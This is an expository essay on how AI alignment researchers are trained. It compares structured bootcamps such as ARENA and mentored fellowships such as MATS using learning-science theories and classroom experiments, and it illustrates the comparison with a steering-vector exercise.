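# Guided curricula and open-ended projects in the training of alignment researchers

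## How alignment researchers are trained

AI alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems act as their developers and users intend, and how to find out when they do not. The people who train for it come from varied backgrounds. LASR Labs, a research programme in London, has taken current undergraduates, engineers with ten years at Google, and people with doctorates in chemistry or physics who had never worked directly on AI safety.

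Trainees usually begin with structured exercises and go on to open-ended projects. A structured exercise has a set goal, set steps and a known solution that learners can check their work against. An open-ended project is research on a question with no known answer, where the learner makes at least some of the choices of question, method and stopping point. It is difficult to decide when a trainee should move from exercises to projects. A trainee who starts a project too early may lack the skills to make progress, and one who starts too late has spent months on problems that others had already solved.

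No controlled trial appears to have compared guided curricula with open-ended projects for training alignment researchers, so the evidence has to come from teaching experiments in other subjects, studies of research students, the programmes' own reports, and people who mentor and hire. Its implications for alignment trainees depend on what the exercises and projects involve.

### ARENA, a taught bootcamp

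ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, is a bootcamp of four to five weeks at a shared office for AI safety organisations in London. It ran three times in 2026, with starts in January, May and October. The summer round of ARENA kept to this timetable:

| Dates in 2026 | Subject | Some of the contents |
|---|---|---|
| 25–29 May (optional) | Neural network fundamentals | PyTorch, a programming library for neural networks; how networks learn from their errors |
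| 1–5 June | Transformers and mechanistic interpretability | Building a small language model; tools for reading its internal states |
| 8–12 June | Reinforcement learning | Agents that learn from rewards; training language models on human feedback |
| 15–19 June | Evaluations of language models | Writing tests for dangerous abilities; building AI agents |
| 22–26 June | Capstone projects | A one-week research project, alongside careers talks |

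Transformers are the type of neural network used in current language models. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how neural networks' internal computations produce their behaviour.

On a typical day, participants hear a lecture in the morning and then work in pairs through a notebook, a document that mixes explanations with runnable code. Pairs who get stuck call a teaching assistant through a chat channel. In the evening, everyone fills in a two-minute form, and an algorithm uses the answers to match people who work well together.

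*How ARENA course material gets made*, an account by one of its main writers, describes how a notebook is written. The writer starts from a published result, preferably one with code, and reproduces it, adding explanations between the blocks of code and wrapping the code in short, heavily commented functions. The writer then divides the finished replication into exercises, each of which should test one idea. For a notebook on path patching, a method for tracing how information travels between the parts of a model, the writer found many variants of the method, some of them complicated, and made the simplest one the first exercise. Places where the writer got stuck tend to become hints. Each section opens with a few learning objectives and should end with something satisfying, such as a plot or some text from a model, rather than just a passed test.

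The learner therefore gets an explanation of the step with a prompt to write some code, a documented function to complete, a test that checks the function, hints, and an annotated solution. The writer has already decided which result to reproduce, what order to take the steps in, which tools to use, and which dead ends to skip. The writer's own replication was taken up with these decisions, and the learner never sees most of them.

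*New ARENA material* (2026), which announced new notebooks, leans towards recommending that more learners use language models to get through the material faster and complete only the exercises that seem worth the effort.

Participants get less guidance as the course goes on. In the interpretability week, those who finish the core exercises choose from a large set of further ones. Some participants in the summer round found that the evaluations exercises gave them less immediate feedback on whether their work was on track. For the capstone in the last week, participants choose a research paper and replicate its results, and some extend them. One example ARENA gives is applying the method of a known interpretability paper to parts of a model that the paper did not explain. Teaching assistants are still present that week, but participants no longer have a solution to look up.

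### MATS, a mentored fellowship

MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security) is a fellowship in Berkeley and London. Each fellow works full-time for ten to twelve weeks on a research project under an experienced researcher. MATS's *Summer 2026* page lists 120 fellows and 100 mentors for that cohort, the largest up to then. Fellows can expect at least an hour a week with their mentor and messages in between. They traditionally hand in a research plan halfway through and present their work at a symposium at the end. Those who do well may apply for a funded extension of six to twelve months, and in recent cohorts about 80 percent of applicants got one.

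Most fellows also meet every week with a research manager on MATS's staff. According to MATS's *Research Manager* advertisement, the manager comments on directions and drafts, removes obstacles, and makes sure there is a plan for getting the project where it needs to be. These fellows therefore have two people who can notice a project going wrong, though the research manager may know little about the technical details.

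At MATS, how much a fellow decides depends on the stream, a research agenda led by one or more mentors. In a stream on cybersecurity benchmarks, the mentors assign the direction and the fellows choose the tactics. In a stream that Anthropic shares with other organisations, dozens of researchers pitch projects at the start of the summer. Fellows try some out for about a week, state their preferences, and get a project in the second week. MATS's *Autumn 2026* page includes a biosecurity stream that gives the fellow more freedom to scope their own project, if the mentor agrees. That mentor offers two half-hour meetings a week and will not debug code.

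Arthur Conmy, who mentors an interpretability stream, tells applicants that steering a project is easier than teaching someone from scratch to execute quickly. If other mentors feel the same, fellows can rely on a mentor's judgement but need to arrive already able to do technical work quickly.

### The steps between a notebook and a project of one's own

Several forms of work lie between guided curricula and open-ended projects. They differ in who chooses the question, the method, and the standard for success.

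| Form of work | Who chooses the question | Who chooses the method | What settles success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked notebook | The notebook's writer | The writer, step by step | Tests and a written solution |
| Replication of a paper | The paper's authors, though the learner may pick the paper | The authors, with gaps for the learner to fill | Agreement with the published result |
| Short project on a given question | A mentor, or a list of suggested problems | The learner | The learner's own checks, and a mentor's comments if there is a mentor |
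| Mentored project | Mentor and learner, in shares that vary | The learner, with weekly correction | The mentor's judgement, and later that of reviewers |
| Self-chosen project | The learner | The learner | The learner's judgement first, then that of other researchers |

Replicating a paper falls between an exercise and a project. The answer is known, as in an exercise, but the learner has to work out the steps and guess details that the paper leaves out. When the results differ from the paper's, the learner has to find out whether the cause is a bug in the code, a wrong guess or an error in the paper.

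Short projects have no known answer, but the stakes are still low. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind who has supervised about 60 MATS fellows, recommends that beginners spend at most a month on the basics and then do throwaway projects of one to five days each. Beginners mostly lack research taste, the ability to judge which questions and approaches are worth pursuing, so Nanda advises them to "find a way to cheat" by taking a question from a mentor or making a small extension to an existing paper. They practice choosing their own questions later, through exercises such as writing down at least twenty ideas before judging which are good.

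A learner need not take over all three choices at once. A fellow in the cybersecurity stream can choose the method but has almost no say in the question. An ARENA participant in the last week can pick the paper, but the published result determines what counts as success. "More guidance" can therefore mean help with any of the three choices, and a trainee may need help with one long after managing the others alone.

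### One example at both ends

A language model passes long lists of numbers, called activations, from layer to layer. A steering vector is another such list, which a researcher adds to the activations as the model writes, to push the text in some direction. Nanda's exercises for beginners include building a steering vector for happiness.

The learner has a language model write 32 happy prompts and 32 sad ones, runs each through GPT-2 Small, an early and very small model from OpenAI, and records the activations at a middle layer. If h(x) stands for the activations on prompt x, the happiness vector is

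v = (average of h(x) over the happy prompts) − (average of h(x) over the sad prompts).

While the model answers test prompts, the learner replaces the model's activations h with h + αv, where α sets the strength of the change. A second language model then rates how happy the answers seem. The learner knows beforehand that the rating should rise, so if it stays flat, they can look for a bug or a badly chosen α.

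The exercise leaves open what v is. The happy prompts may differ from the sad ones in topic, length or vocabulary as well as in mood, and the subtraction keeps every consistent difference. A vector that did no more than make cheerful words likelier would raise the rating too. Whether such a vector represents an emotion, as a concept that the model uses across many situations, is a research question. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, took it up for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a far larger model made by Anthropic. Someone who works on that question has to settle matters that the exercise settles in advance or never raises:

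- What would count as an answer. Sofroniew and colleagues looked for internal states that respond to an emotion concept across different contexts and also change what the model does. They left aside whether the model feels anything.
- Which emotions to compare. They used 171 emotion words, and from the average for each emotion they subtracted the average over all of them, where the exercise subtracts a single opposite.
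- Which texts to use. They had the model write 1,200 short stories for each emotion, spread over 100 topics. *Do LLMs “Feel”?*, a study of the components that produce emotional expression, went another way and kept emotion words out of the input texts, so that differences in the activations could not come from the words themselves.
- Where in the text and the model to measure. They averaged from the 50th token of each story onwards (a token is a word or a piece of one), by which point the emotion should be apparent, and mostly reported a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model.
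- Which unrelated influences to remove. They found the main directions in which activations vary on emotionally neutral text and took these out of the vectors. Their qualitative findings also held without this step, but they could learn that only by trying it both ways.
- How to rule out a mere response to wording. In one test they kept a message about taking a painkiller almost constant and varied the dose from safe to dangerous. The vectors' activations changed with the dose.
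- How to test for cause. They had the model choose between pairs drawn from 64 activities and turned the choices into Elo scores, the rating system used in chess. Adding the "blissful" vector while the model read about an activity raised the activity's score by 212 points on average; "hostile" lowered it by 303.
- Which models to study. They studied one. Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), in *Steering off Course*, had criticised earlier research on steering for reporting results on only a few models, which leaves it unclear how robust the methods are.
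- When to stop, and what to claim. They concluded that the vectors influence behaviour. They did not conclude that the model has feelings, or that the vectors by themselves keep a lasting record of any one character's mood.

Sixteen researchers at a leading AI company shared those decisions. A trainee's project would be much smaller, and a mentor would probably make several of the decisions for the trainee.

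Course writers can also build some of these decisions into exercises. In one notebook from *New ARENA material*, the learner gets a failed steering experiment and has to explain the failure mechanistically. In another, the learner builds a system that generates contrasting prompts, scores the model's replies and filters out the poor ones. Such exercises let the learner practise doubt on a case that someone else already understands. How much this helps with an unsolved case depends on transfer, which means applying what was learned to problems unlike those practised.

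### How many people train

ARENA's summer 2026 round drew 571 applications, up from about 370 for the previous round. ARENA lists 30 offers in one part of its report and 35 people selected in another; 27 people started and 26 finished. The winter round had 29 participants and the autumn round had about 30 places, so the bootcamp had room for about 85 people that year.

MATS is larger and about as hard to get into. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* reports 2,203 applications and 126 offers for summer 2026, an offer rate of 5.7 percent. The previous cohort drew 1,296 completed applications, according to MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*. The number of mentors has grown faster than the number of fellows. MATS's *Summer 2025* page lists 57 mentors for 98 fellows, and a year later there were 100 mentors for 120 fellows. MATS moved to three fellowships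 a year in autumn 2026.

According to an estimate from spring 2026, 2,000 to 2,500 people would finish AI safety research fellowships that year. Many of these programmes accept fewer than 3 percent of applicants.

Few of those admitted are complete beginners. MATS welcomes technical researchers who have no machine learning experience but show research potential. But in summer 2026, research skills made up half of an applicant's score for its largest track, the empirical one, and technical execution made up 35 percent. Of the 26 people who finished ARENA that summer, twelve had or were working towards a doctorate. Eight came from AI safety jobs or fellowships, so some people evidently return to notebooks after they have begun research.

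Such selection makes the programmes' results hard to interpret. MATS reports that 75 percent of its alumni from before 2026 now work in the field, but those alumni were already strong applicants, and some would have entered the field without the fellowship.

### How to read an effect size

An experiment can deal with the selection problem by randomly assigning similar learners to one of two kinds of teaching. Researchers often report the result as an effect size, d, which is the difference between the two groups' average scores divided by the spread of scores within the groups. The usual measure of spread is the standard deviation, which is roughly how far a typical score is from its group's average.

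Suppose that learners taught in a new way average 65 points on a test, learners taught in the usual way average 60, and the standard deviation in each group is 10. Then

d = (65 − 60) / 10 = 0.5.

If the scores follow a bell curve, 69 percent of the untreated learners score below 65, so the average treated learner is at about the 69th percentile of the untreated group. With no effect, the average treated learner would be at the 50th. A d of 0.2 corresponds to the 58th percentile and a d of 0.8 to the 79th. A negative d means the treated group did worse.

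Even at d = 0.5, the groups overlap a great deal. A randomly chosen treated learner scores higher than a randomly chosen untreated one only about 64 times in 100. Some studies report g, which is d corrected slightly downward for small samples. With 13 learners in each group, a d of 0.50 becomes a g of 0.48.

The size of d depends on how much scores vary within the groups. The same five points would give a d of only 0.25 if the standard deviation were 20. Learners selected for similar ability may well have a narrower spread of scores than a mixed school class, so the same gain would produce a larger d. An effect size from a classroom therefore cannot be applied directly to a fellowship.

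## Theories of why beginners and experts need different help

A classroom result applies to a research fellowship only if the same cause operates in both, and theories of learning propose what such causes might be. Most of the case for guided teaching rests on cognitive load theory, which the educational psychologist John Sweller developed in *Cognitive Load During Problem Solving* (1988) to explain why solving problems is often a poor way to learn how to solve them.

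### Working memory and schemas

Working memory holds new information briefly while a person uses it. An old estimate puts its capacity at about seven items, and a later one at about four. Kirschner, Sweller and Clark, in *Why Minimal Guidance During Instruction Does Not Work*, conjecture that it may be only two or three when a person has to work on the items as well as hold them. Almost all of this information is lost within 30 seconds unless the person rehearses it.

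These limits apply only to new information. After a brief look at a chess position from a real game, experts can rebuild far more of it than novices, but they do no better than novices when the pieces are placed at random. Experts evidently recognise whole arrangements stored in long-term memory.

*Cognitive Load Theory, Learning Difficulty, and Instructional Design* (Sweller, 1994) attributes skill to schemas, which are organised pieces of long-term knowledge that let a person handle many details as one. Most people who have finished an algebra course can solve (a + b)/c = d for a, even if a long expression replaces d, because they recognise the type of problem. With practice, people also come to use schemas automatically, just as adults read without attending to single letters. Acquiring schemas and using them automatically both free working memory.

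The difficulty of a task depends on how many unfamiliar elements the learner must consider at once. Schmidt, Loyens and colleagues (2007) give the example of language learning in *Problem-Based Learning is Compatible with Human Cognitive Architecture*. A learner can pick up foreign vocabulary one word at a time, but applying the grammar means thinking about all the words in a sentence together with the syntax and tense.

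Cognitive load is the demand that a task makes on working memory. Intrinsic load comes from the material itself, and extraneous load comes from poor presentation or needless activity. Sweller argues that extraneous load does little harm when intrinsic load is low. For example, a learner can still memorise a badly laid-out list of PyTorch functions one function at a time, but may be unable to follow a badly laid-out derivation.

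### Why searching can crowd out learning

Sweller uses a geometry problem to illustrate the effort that searching for a solution takes. A triangle has an exterior angle of 110 degrees, and one of the two interior angles opposite it is 50 degrees. The learner has to find X, which is vertically opposite the other of those two interior angles.

Novices usually work backwards from the goal, a method called means-ends analysis. For example, suppose a geometry problem asks for an angle X, which equals an unknown interior angle of a triangle. Finding that interior angle becomes a subgoal. An exterior angle of the triangle is 110 degrees and equals the sum of the two opposite interior angles. One of these is 50 degrees, so the unknown angle and X are both 110 − 50 = 60 degrees.

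This is an efficient way to get the answer, but the learner has to keep in mind the goal, the subgoal, the given angles and several theorems that might help. The search uses up the attention they need to notice which theorem suits which arrangement of lines, so they can get the answer of 60 degrees and be hardly better prepared for the next diagram.

A worked example, which is a problem together with its full step-by-step solution, removes the search. For the algebra problem above, it would read:

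(a + b)/c = d
a + b = dc
a = dc − b

In a worked example, the learner only has to look at two neighbouring lines and the rule that connects them. Sweller also describes the goal-free problem, which in geometry asks the learner to find as many angles as possible instead of one in particular. With no goal to work back from, the learner attends to the moves each arrangement allows. Sweller warns that this may be quite unsuitable when a very large number of moves are possible and many are trivial.

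### A beginner's bug

Consider a beginner who is coding attention, the step in which a transformer moves information between positions in a text. For each position, the model computes three lists of numbers: a query q, a key k and a value v. The weight of position j in the result for position i is

w_ij = softmax_j(q_i · k_j / √d),

where d is the length of a query and softmax turns the scores for position i into positive weights that add up to 1. The output at position i is the average of the values with these weights. A model runs many copies of this step, called heads, side by side.

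The idea is short, but the code also needs the right shapes. Suppose the learner runs 2 texts of 10 tokens each through a model with 12 heads and queries of length 64. The queries and the keys each form a tensor (a block of numbers) of shape (2, 10, 12, 64). The scores should have shape (2, 12, 10, 10), with one number for each text, head and pair of positions. A learner can easily swap the last two axes of the keys and multiply straight away by mistake. The result then has shape (2, 10, 12, 12), because the code has compared heads with heads at the same position. PyTorch raises an error only at the next step, when the learner adds a 10 × 10 mask to hide later positions from earlier ones, and the error message is about a mismatch between 12 and 10.

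To find the cause of the error, the learner has to think about four axes, the rules for multiplying tensors and for adding tensors of different shapes, and what the scores are supposed to mean. That leaves little capacity for asking why the scores become weights or what the mask is for. Some learners will swap axes until the error goes away and end up with a function that works but no better understanding of attention. If the texts had been 12 tokens long, the wrong code would have run without an error. An experienced engineer, who knows "text, head, position, position" as a single pattern, would probably spot the two 12s immediately.

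Tracing the bug is extraneous load for someone learning what attention does, and a notebook can remove that load by giving the expected tensor shape beside each line. But someone learning to debug needs to practice tracing it. Cognitive load theory can help a teacher with either goal, but it doesn't determine which one a future researcher should pursue first.

### The argument against minimal guidance

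In 2006, Kirschner and colleagues turned this account of memory against a family of teaching methods that included discovery, problem-based and inquiry learning. In discovery learning, learners must find the concepts or procedures with little or no explanation beforehand. Guided instruction explains or shows them. The argument for guided instruction runs as follows:

1. Learning is a change in long-term memory. Experts solve problems well because of what they have stored there.
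2. Working memory can process only a few new elements at a time, though it has no such limit for familiar ones.
3. Learners who have to find a solution must search for it. The search fills working memory and need not add anything to long-term memory.
4. A full explanation spares learners the search. They construct their own understanding either way, and complete information helps them construct a more accurate one.
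5. The way experts work in a field differs from the way beginners best learn it, because experts investigate with knowledge that beginners lack.
6. Controlled experiments, including those on worked examples, almost uniformly favour guidance for beginners.

Kirschner and colleagues limit their conclusion to novice and intermediate learners. They concede that the advantage of guidance shrinks once learners know enough to guide themselves, and that the benefit of worked examples then disappears and eventually reverses.

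The expertise reversal effect is the finding that help which benefits learners with little knowledge of a task can hinder those who already know it. Kalyuga (2007), in *Expertise Reversal Effect and Its Implications for Learner-Tailored Instruction*, explains how this could happen. An expert's stored knowledge directs attention and determines the next step, as instructions do for a beginner. An expert who also gets instructions has to reconcile them with that knowledge, which uses up mental capacity for no benefit.

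Kalyuga defines expertise relative to a particular task, so even a preschool child can be an expert at folding paper. An engineer with ten years' experience may be an expert in tensor shapes but a beginner at testing what causes a language model's behaviour. If so, a trainee's job title or degree is a poor guide to what help they need.

Clark, Kirschner and Sweller later stated their view more broadly in *Putting Students on the Path to Learning* (2012). They recommend full guidance for everyone but experts, and they count virtually all students as novices. They say that teachers should fade their explanations (remove them gradually) as students' skill grows, and that projects are useful for practising recently learned material but should not be used to discover it. ARENA's capstone week follows the exercises, which is close to this recommendation.

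The argument depends mostly on its claim about search, which is also the easiest to doubt. Kirschner and colleagues show that people can search for a long time and learn almost nothing, but not that this always happens. A failed attempt can at least teach that an approach fails, which is more useful in research than in school geometry, where the right theorem is in the textbook.

The argument also does little to explain why people persist. Matuschak's main objection, in the reading notes *Kirschner et al*, is that it neglects motivation, feeling and meaning. Kirschner and colleagues do cite earlier work by Clark in which weaker learners who chose a less guided version of a course tended to like it even though they learned less. Enjoyment is therefore poor evidence of learning, but it may still affect whether someone stays with a project for months.

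### The replies and the authors' answer

In 2007, *Educational Psychologist*, which had published the argument, printed three commentaries on it and a reply. In *Scaffolding and Achievement in Problem-Based and Inquiry Learning*, Hmelo-Silver, Duncan and Chinn (2007) agree that there is little evidence for teaching without guidance, but object to Kirschner and colleagues classing problem-based and inquiry teaching as unguided.

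In problem-based teaching, a small group starts on a problem before anyone has taught them the material. In medical courses, the group keeps a whiteboard with columns for the facts of the case, its hypotheses, what it needs to learn and its plan. A tutor presses students to explain their reasoning and may give a short lecture once they can see why they need it. Software can also provide structure. Model-It, a program for modelling systems such as a polluted stream, requires pupils to plan a model before they start building it. Educational researchers call such temporary support scaffolding.

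Schmidt and colleagues, two of whom had also worked on cognitive load theory, add that problem-based courses can adjust the amount of help. Beginners get a short list of readings, and more advanced students search for their own. Tutors keep groups from spending too long on dead ends.

As evidence, Schmidt and colleagues describe an experiment with 14-year-olds who had never heard of osmosis, the movement of water through a membrane. Half discussed why a red blood cell bursts in pure water and shrinks in salt water. One group guessed that the membrane had valves, and another that the cell was full of tiny sponges. The other half discussed an unrelated problem. Everyone then read the same six pages on osmosis, and those who had discussed the blood cell remembered 40 percent more. Among students who had studied osmosis a few weeks earlier, the gain was only 11 percent. The students who knew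 least therefore gained most from an unguided attempt, which is hard to reconcile with a simple reading of cognitive load theory.

In *Why Minimally Guided Teaching Techniques Do Not Work*, Sweller, Kirschner and Clark (2007) reply that the comparison group was poorly chosen, because thinking about a relevant problem will naturally help more than thinking about an irrelevant one. They want a comparison with students who spend the same time on the blood-cell problem together with a clear explanation of it. They expect the students given the explanation to do better, but they are extrapolating from worked-example experiments on other material. They also dismiss comparisons of whole courses, because these change the content, the materials and the teaching method at once.

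Sweller and colleagues agree that some scaffolding is better than none. They add that the "ultimate scaffold" is all the information a learner needs, including the complete solution. By the end of the exchange, both camps wanted to give beginners a great deal of help, but they still disagreed about whether a teacher should ever hold back a solution that would be easy to give.

### The assistance dilemma

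Kenneth Koedinger and Vincent Aleven, who study tutoring software, call the choice between giving and withholding help the assistance dilemma. According to LearnLab's *Assistance dilemma*, a summary from their research centre, both options have drawbacks. Learners who get little help have to generate the knowledge themselves, but may flounder, become frustrated and waste time. Learners who get a lot of help receive information they would not have generated, but may be less attentive or form no lasting memory of it.

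A teaching assistant faces the dilemma when a pair gets stuck on the attention bug. The assistant can point to the faulty line, ask what shape the scores should have, or come back in ten minutes. Pointing to the line is quickest. Asking about the shape directs the pair to the right place but leaves them to find the fault. Waiting is best only if they are close to finding it, which the assistant has to guess.

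A 1975 experiment suggests that tutors can do well by adjusting their help, and that a complete solution is not always the best help. As VanLehn (2007) describes it, Wood and Middleton studied young children learning to assemble a puzzle and found that they gained most from tutors who gave them just enough information to move forward. Three tutors mostly showed the child how to assemble the whole puzzle and then asked the child to do the same, which Wood and Middleton called disastrous. This result is compatible with cognitive load theory, because a full demonstration may contain more steps than a child can hold in mind and, unlike a written example, does not stay in view.

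The dilemma gets harder when a problem has many solutions. *Does Knowing When Help Is Needed Improve Subgoal Hint Performance*, by Alam, Maniktala and colleagues, makes this point about logic proofs, where a student who departs from the expected route may be lost or may have found another way. A research mentor often cannot tell which has happened.

Koedinger and Aleven's dilemma is more a statement of the problem than a theory of learning. It predicts that too much help and too little will both do harm, but not how much help to give on a particular task. That requires measurements for the task, and LearnLab proposes measuring how the best level of help varies with the goal and with what the student already knows.

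### Struggle as preparation

Hmelo-Silver and colleagues suggest that letting learners struggle before they are taught can help because an explanation is more useful to people who have already discovered that they need it. Schmidt and colleagues suggest that discussing a problem first also helps because it brings to mind what learners already know about it, and even partly wrong ideas give the new information something to connect to. In productive failure, a design built on this view, learners attempt a problem before being taught its solution, and the teacher then refers to their attempts.

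The steering exercise from the previous section could work this way. Before reading published research, the learner would list everything besides mood that might make happy prompts differ from sad ones. They might think of length and topic but miss vocabulary. They would then read about the painkiller test, which Sofroniew and colleagues used to rule out a mere response to wording. A learner who has just tried to find such a control is more likely to understand its purpose.

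Learners may well learn little during the attempt itself, which is consistent with both cognitive load theory and the preparation view. On the preparation view, the benefit comes later, in what learners take from the explanation, so a test given straight after the attempt would miss it.

The view depends on two conditions that matter for trainees. Learners first need some relevant knowledge, as the 14-year-olds had when they thought of sponges. A trainee who does not know what an activation is has little to try. Teaching also has to follow the attempt. Three unproductive weeks on a project with no explanation at the end would simply be a failure, and neither Schmidt's nor Hmelo-Silver's argument justifies it.

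### Whether these theories cover research

In the cases discussed so far, the teacher has a solution and only has to decide when to show it, but nobody has the solution to an open research problem. Worked-example experiments cannot use such problems, because they compare learners who get only a problem with learners who also get its solution. Schmidt and colleagues raise a related objection, that the evidence for guidance comes mostly from highly structured domains, where a task may have many interacting elements but seldom has several paths or several acceptable answers. Sweller and colleagues' reply is mainly about experimental design and largely leaves this point unaddressed.

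Cognitive load theory still applies to much of what a researcher must learn. A trainee can study finished projects as worked examples, and Sweller and colleagues recommend case studies for this purpose. These examples would have to include the reasoning that a published paper leaves out, such as why the researchers dropped their first method.

Cognitive load theory fits the choice of a research problem least well, because means-ends analysis starts from a goal and a researcher looking for a question does not have one yet. Free exploration resembles a goal-free problem, but Sweller's warning about such problems applies strongly to it, because someone exploring a language model can make thousands of plots, most of them uninteresting.

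Sweller and colleagues come closest to a theory of research skill in their reply to the third commentary, by the psychologist Deanna Kuhn. Kuhn wants schools to put more weight on inquiry skills because scientific findings keep changing. Sweller and colleagues object that in fifty years researchers had not identified a general inquiry skill that anyone could describe and teach. They think the most important knowledge for devising a new experiment is knowledge of the field's theories and findings.

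If they are right, research taste consists largely of schemas about earlier projects, and trainees should acquire it by studying many of them. This is plausible but incomplete. A person is more likely to think of the painkiller test if they know that earlier vectors may have responded to wording alone. But knowledge of the findings does not explain why two people who know the same papers can differ in how well they choose among the questions those papers leave open.

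### Apprenticeship and tacit knowledge

Part of that difference may be tacit knowledge, the philosopher Michael Polanyi's term for what people know but cannot fully put into words. Cognitive load theory suggests that such knowledge could arise because people stop attending to the steps of a skill as it becomes automatic. Kirschner and colleagues note that experts often recognise what to do without being conscious of it. For example, a mentor may glance at a plot, distrust it, and struggle to explain why. Someone writing a notebook for a curriculum can include only what they can state, so the curriculum may leave out some of what they know.

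Apprentices learn skills by working beside someone who has them. Hmelo-Silver and colleagues draw on cognitive apprenticeship, which Collins, Brown and Newman described in 1989. It applies the same method to thinking. The mentor demonstrates how to approach a task, coaches the learner through it with hints and questions, and gradually withdraws. Because the mentor does not hand over the final answer, the method can work even when the mentor does not know it. For example, a mentor who does not know whether a vector represents an emotion can still ask what else would produce the same plot.

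Hmelo-Silver and colleagues take their examples from classrooms and medical courses, where the teacher usually knows the answer and can tell when a student has gone wrong. A mentor may be mistaken about the whole research direction, and the apprentice may pick up the mistake along with the skill. Contact time is another limit, because a fellow who sees a mentor for an hour a week will mostly hear judgements on finished work and seldom watch the mentor reach them.

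Sweller and colleagues ask why teachers do not teach the skills of inquiry directly, if those skills can be described. A defender of apprenticeship can reply that many of them are hard to put into words. That reply is hard to test, because nobody can check whether a learner has acquired a skill that no one can specify. The reply is also probably true of only some skills. Kalyuga notes that researchers can find out what knowledge a person is using by having them think aloud during a task. Similarly, a mentor who talks through their doubts about a plot puts some tacit knowledge into words, which a course writer can then turn into an exercise.

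### Predictions for one trainee

Suppose that an engineer who is fluent in PyTorch but has never done research wants to find out whether a steering vector represents happiness.

| Theory | How the engineer should begin | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive load theory | Skip the PyTorch exercises, then study full accounts of how others tested such vectors | Starting with the project would take longer and teach less about which test suits which question |
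| Struggle as preparation | Design a test first, then study the published ones | The first design would be poor, but the engineer would understand the published tests better and adapt them more easily |
| Assistance dilemma | Start with either, with help that varies from step to step | Constant help and no help would both do worse than help that responds to the engineer's progress |
| Apprenticeship | Take a small part in a mentor's project | Good work on notebooks would say little about the engineer's judgement, which would improve with time spent watching the mentor decide |

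None of the theories supports making the engineer work through every notebook from the beginning or leaving them alone with the question for three months. The theories conflict most clearly over whether the engineer should see the published tests before or after trying to design one. A programme could examine this by randomly assigning half its trainees to see the published tests before designing their own and half to see them afterwards, with equal time in total. A few weeks later, it could ask all of them to design a test for a different concept, such as fear.

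## Experiments comparing guided teaching with discovery

Educational researchers have run many trials comparing guided teaching with discovery in school mathematics and science. The results seem contradictory because the trials did not all make the same comparison.

### Worked examples in algebra

Sweller and Cooper published the first well-known test of worked examples in 1985. According to Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, every student first saw two solved algebra problems. One group then read eight more solved problems, while the other group solved the same eight themselves, which took about five times as long. The students who had only read solutions then solved new problems in half the time the other group needed and made fewer errors.

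When Sweller and Cooper controlled for study time, students who had read examples still solved similar problems in about half the time, with a fifth as many errors, according to Matuschak's notes on the paper. But they had no advantage on problems that differed even modestly from the ones they had studied. A trainee who reads a worked implementation of attention might therefore write the same code faster but do no better on an unfamiliar variant.

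Later experiments support the basic effect. *A Meta-analysis of the Worked Examples Effect on Mathematics Performance* (Barbieri, Miller-Cotto and colleagues, 2023) pooled effect sizes from 55 good-quality studies, found by screening 8,033 abstracts and ranging from primary school to university. The average effect was medium-sized (g = 0.48), and worked examples helped both when students were first learning a skill and when they were practising it.

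Surprisingly, correct examples alone produced larger effects than incorrect examples or a mixture of the two. Prompting students to explain the examples to themselves also made the effect smaller, although many teachers would expect the opposite. The ARENA exercise on a failed steering experiment presents something that went wrong and asks the learner to explain it, so it has both of the features associated with smaller effects. This is only weak evidence against the exercise, because Barbieri and colleagues measured performance in mathematics, whereas the exercise is practice in diagnosing failures.

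In most ARENA exercises, the learner completes a partly written function, so the exercises are neither worked examples nor full problems. An article in Communications of the ACM mentions a 1987 study by van Merriënboer and Krammer in which programming students did very well by completing programs instead of writing whole ones. The article calls this research unintuitive, since the obvious way to learn programming is to program, but concludes that doing so is a bad way to start.

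### Teaching children to design a fair experiment

Algebra is a long way from research, but researchers do have to design fair experiments. In *The Equivalence of Learning Paths in Early Science Instruction*, Klahr and Nigam (2004) wanted 112 children aged about nine or ten to learn to change only one thing at a time, which psychologists call the control-of-variables strategy.

The children used two ramps to find out what affects how far a ball rolls. They could change the steepness, surface and length of each ramp, and choose between a golf ball and a rubber ball. A child who rolls a golf ball down a steep, smooth ramp and a rubber ball down a shallow, rough one has confounded the experiment, because any of the three differences could explain the result. A steering experiment that uses happy and sad prompts has the same flaw if the prompts also differ in length.

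Each child first designed four experiments without help. What came next depended on the condition to which Klahr and Nigam had randomly assigned the child:

- With direct instruction, an experimenter set up several good and bad experiments, asked whether each would let the child "tell for sure" that a factor mattered, and then explained the answer.
- With discovery, the child went on designing experiments about the same factors, with no examples, explanations or feedback.

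All the children then designed four more experiments, and those who got at least three right counted as masters of the strategy. Eight children had needed no teaching. That left 52 in each condition, of whom 40 became masters with direct instruction (77 percent) and 12 with discovery (23 percent). Among the children with the lowest starting scores, 69 percent became masters with direct instruction and 15 percent with discovery.

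A week later, a different experimenter, who did not know how each child had been taught, asked all the children to criticise two flawed science-fair posters. One poster was about whether holes in a ping-pong ball affect how far it flies, and the other compared the memories of boys and girls. Each child's score was the number of valid criticisms they made.

| Children | Number | Average score | Average without comments on controlling variables |
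|---|---|---|---|
| Already expert | 8 | 15.1 | 8.1 |
| Masters through discovery | 12 | 13.8 | 9.3 |
| Masters through direct instruction | 40 | 12.5 | 7.5 |
| Non-masters after discovery | 40 | 9.1 | 5.8 |
| Non-masters after direct instruction | 12 | 8.2 | 5.4 |

The two groups of masters did not differ significantly, and Klahr and Nigam conclude that what children learn matters more than how they learn it. This conclusion is less secure than their result on mastery. They randomly assigned children to teaching methods, but this comparison includes only the children who became masters, who may have been better at reasoning anyway. With only 12 masters in the discovery condition, the study could also have missed a moderate advantage for that group.

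Comparing everyone in one condition with everyone in the other avoids the first problem. Weighting the scores in the table by group size gives an average of 11.5 criticisms after direct instruction and 10.2 after discovery. Judging from the spread of scores, d is roughly 0.2, which is small compared with the gap in mastery. Without the comments on controlling variables, the averages are 7.0 and 6.6. The experimenter's explanation therefore helped a great deal with the skill it covered, but much less with the broader skill of judging someone else's research.

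Klahr and Nigam deliberately made both conditions extreme. *Direct Instruction rocks*, a comment from the American Physical Society, accepts their result only for discovery learning with almost no teacher guidance. The children who received direct instruction also handled the ramps and designed their own experiments, so their instruction was not a lecture.

### Whether the advantage lasts

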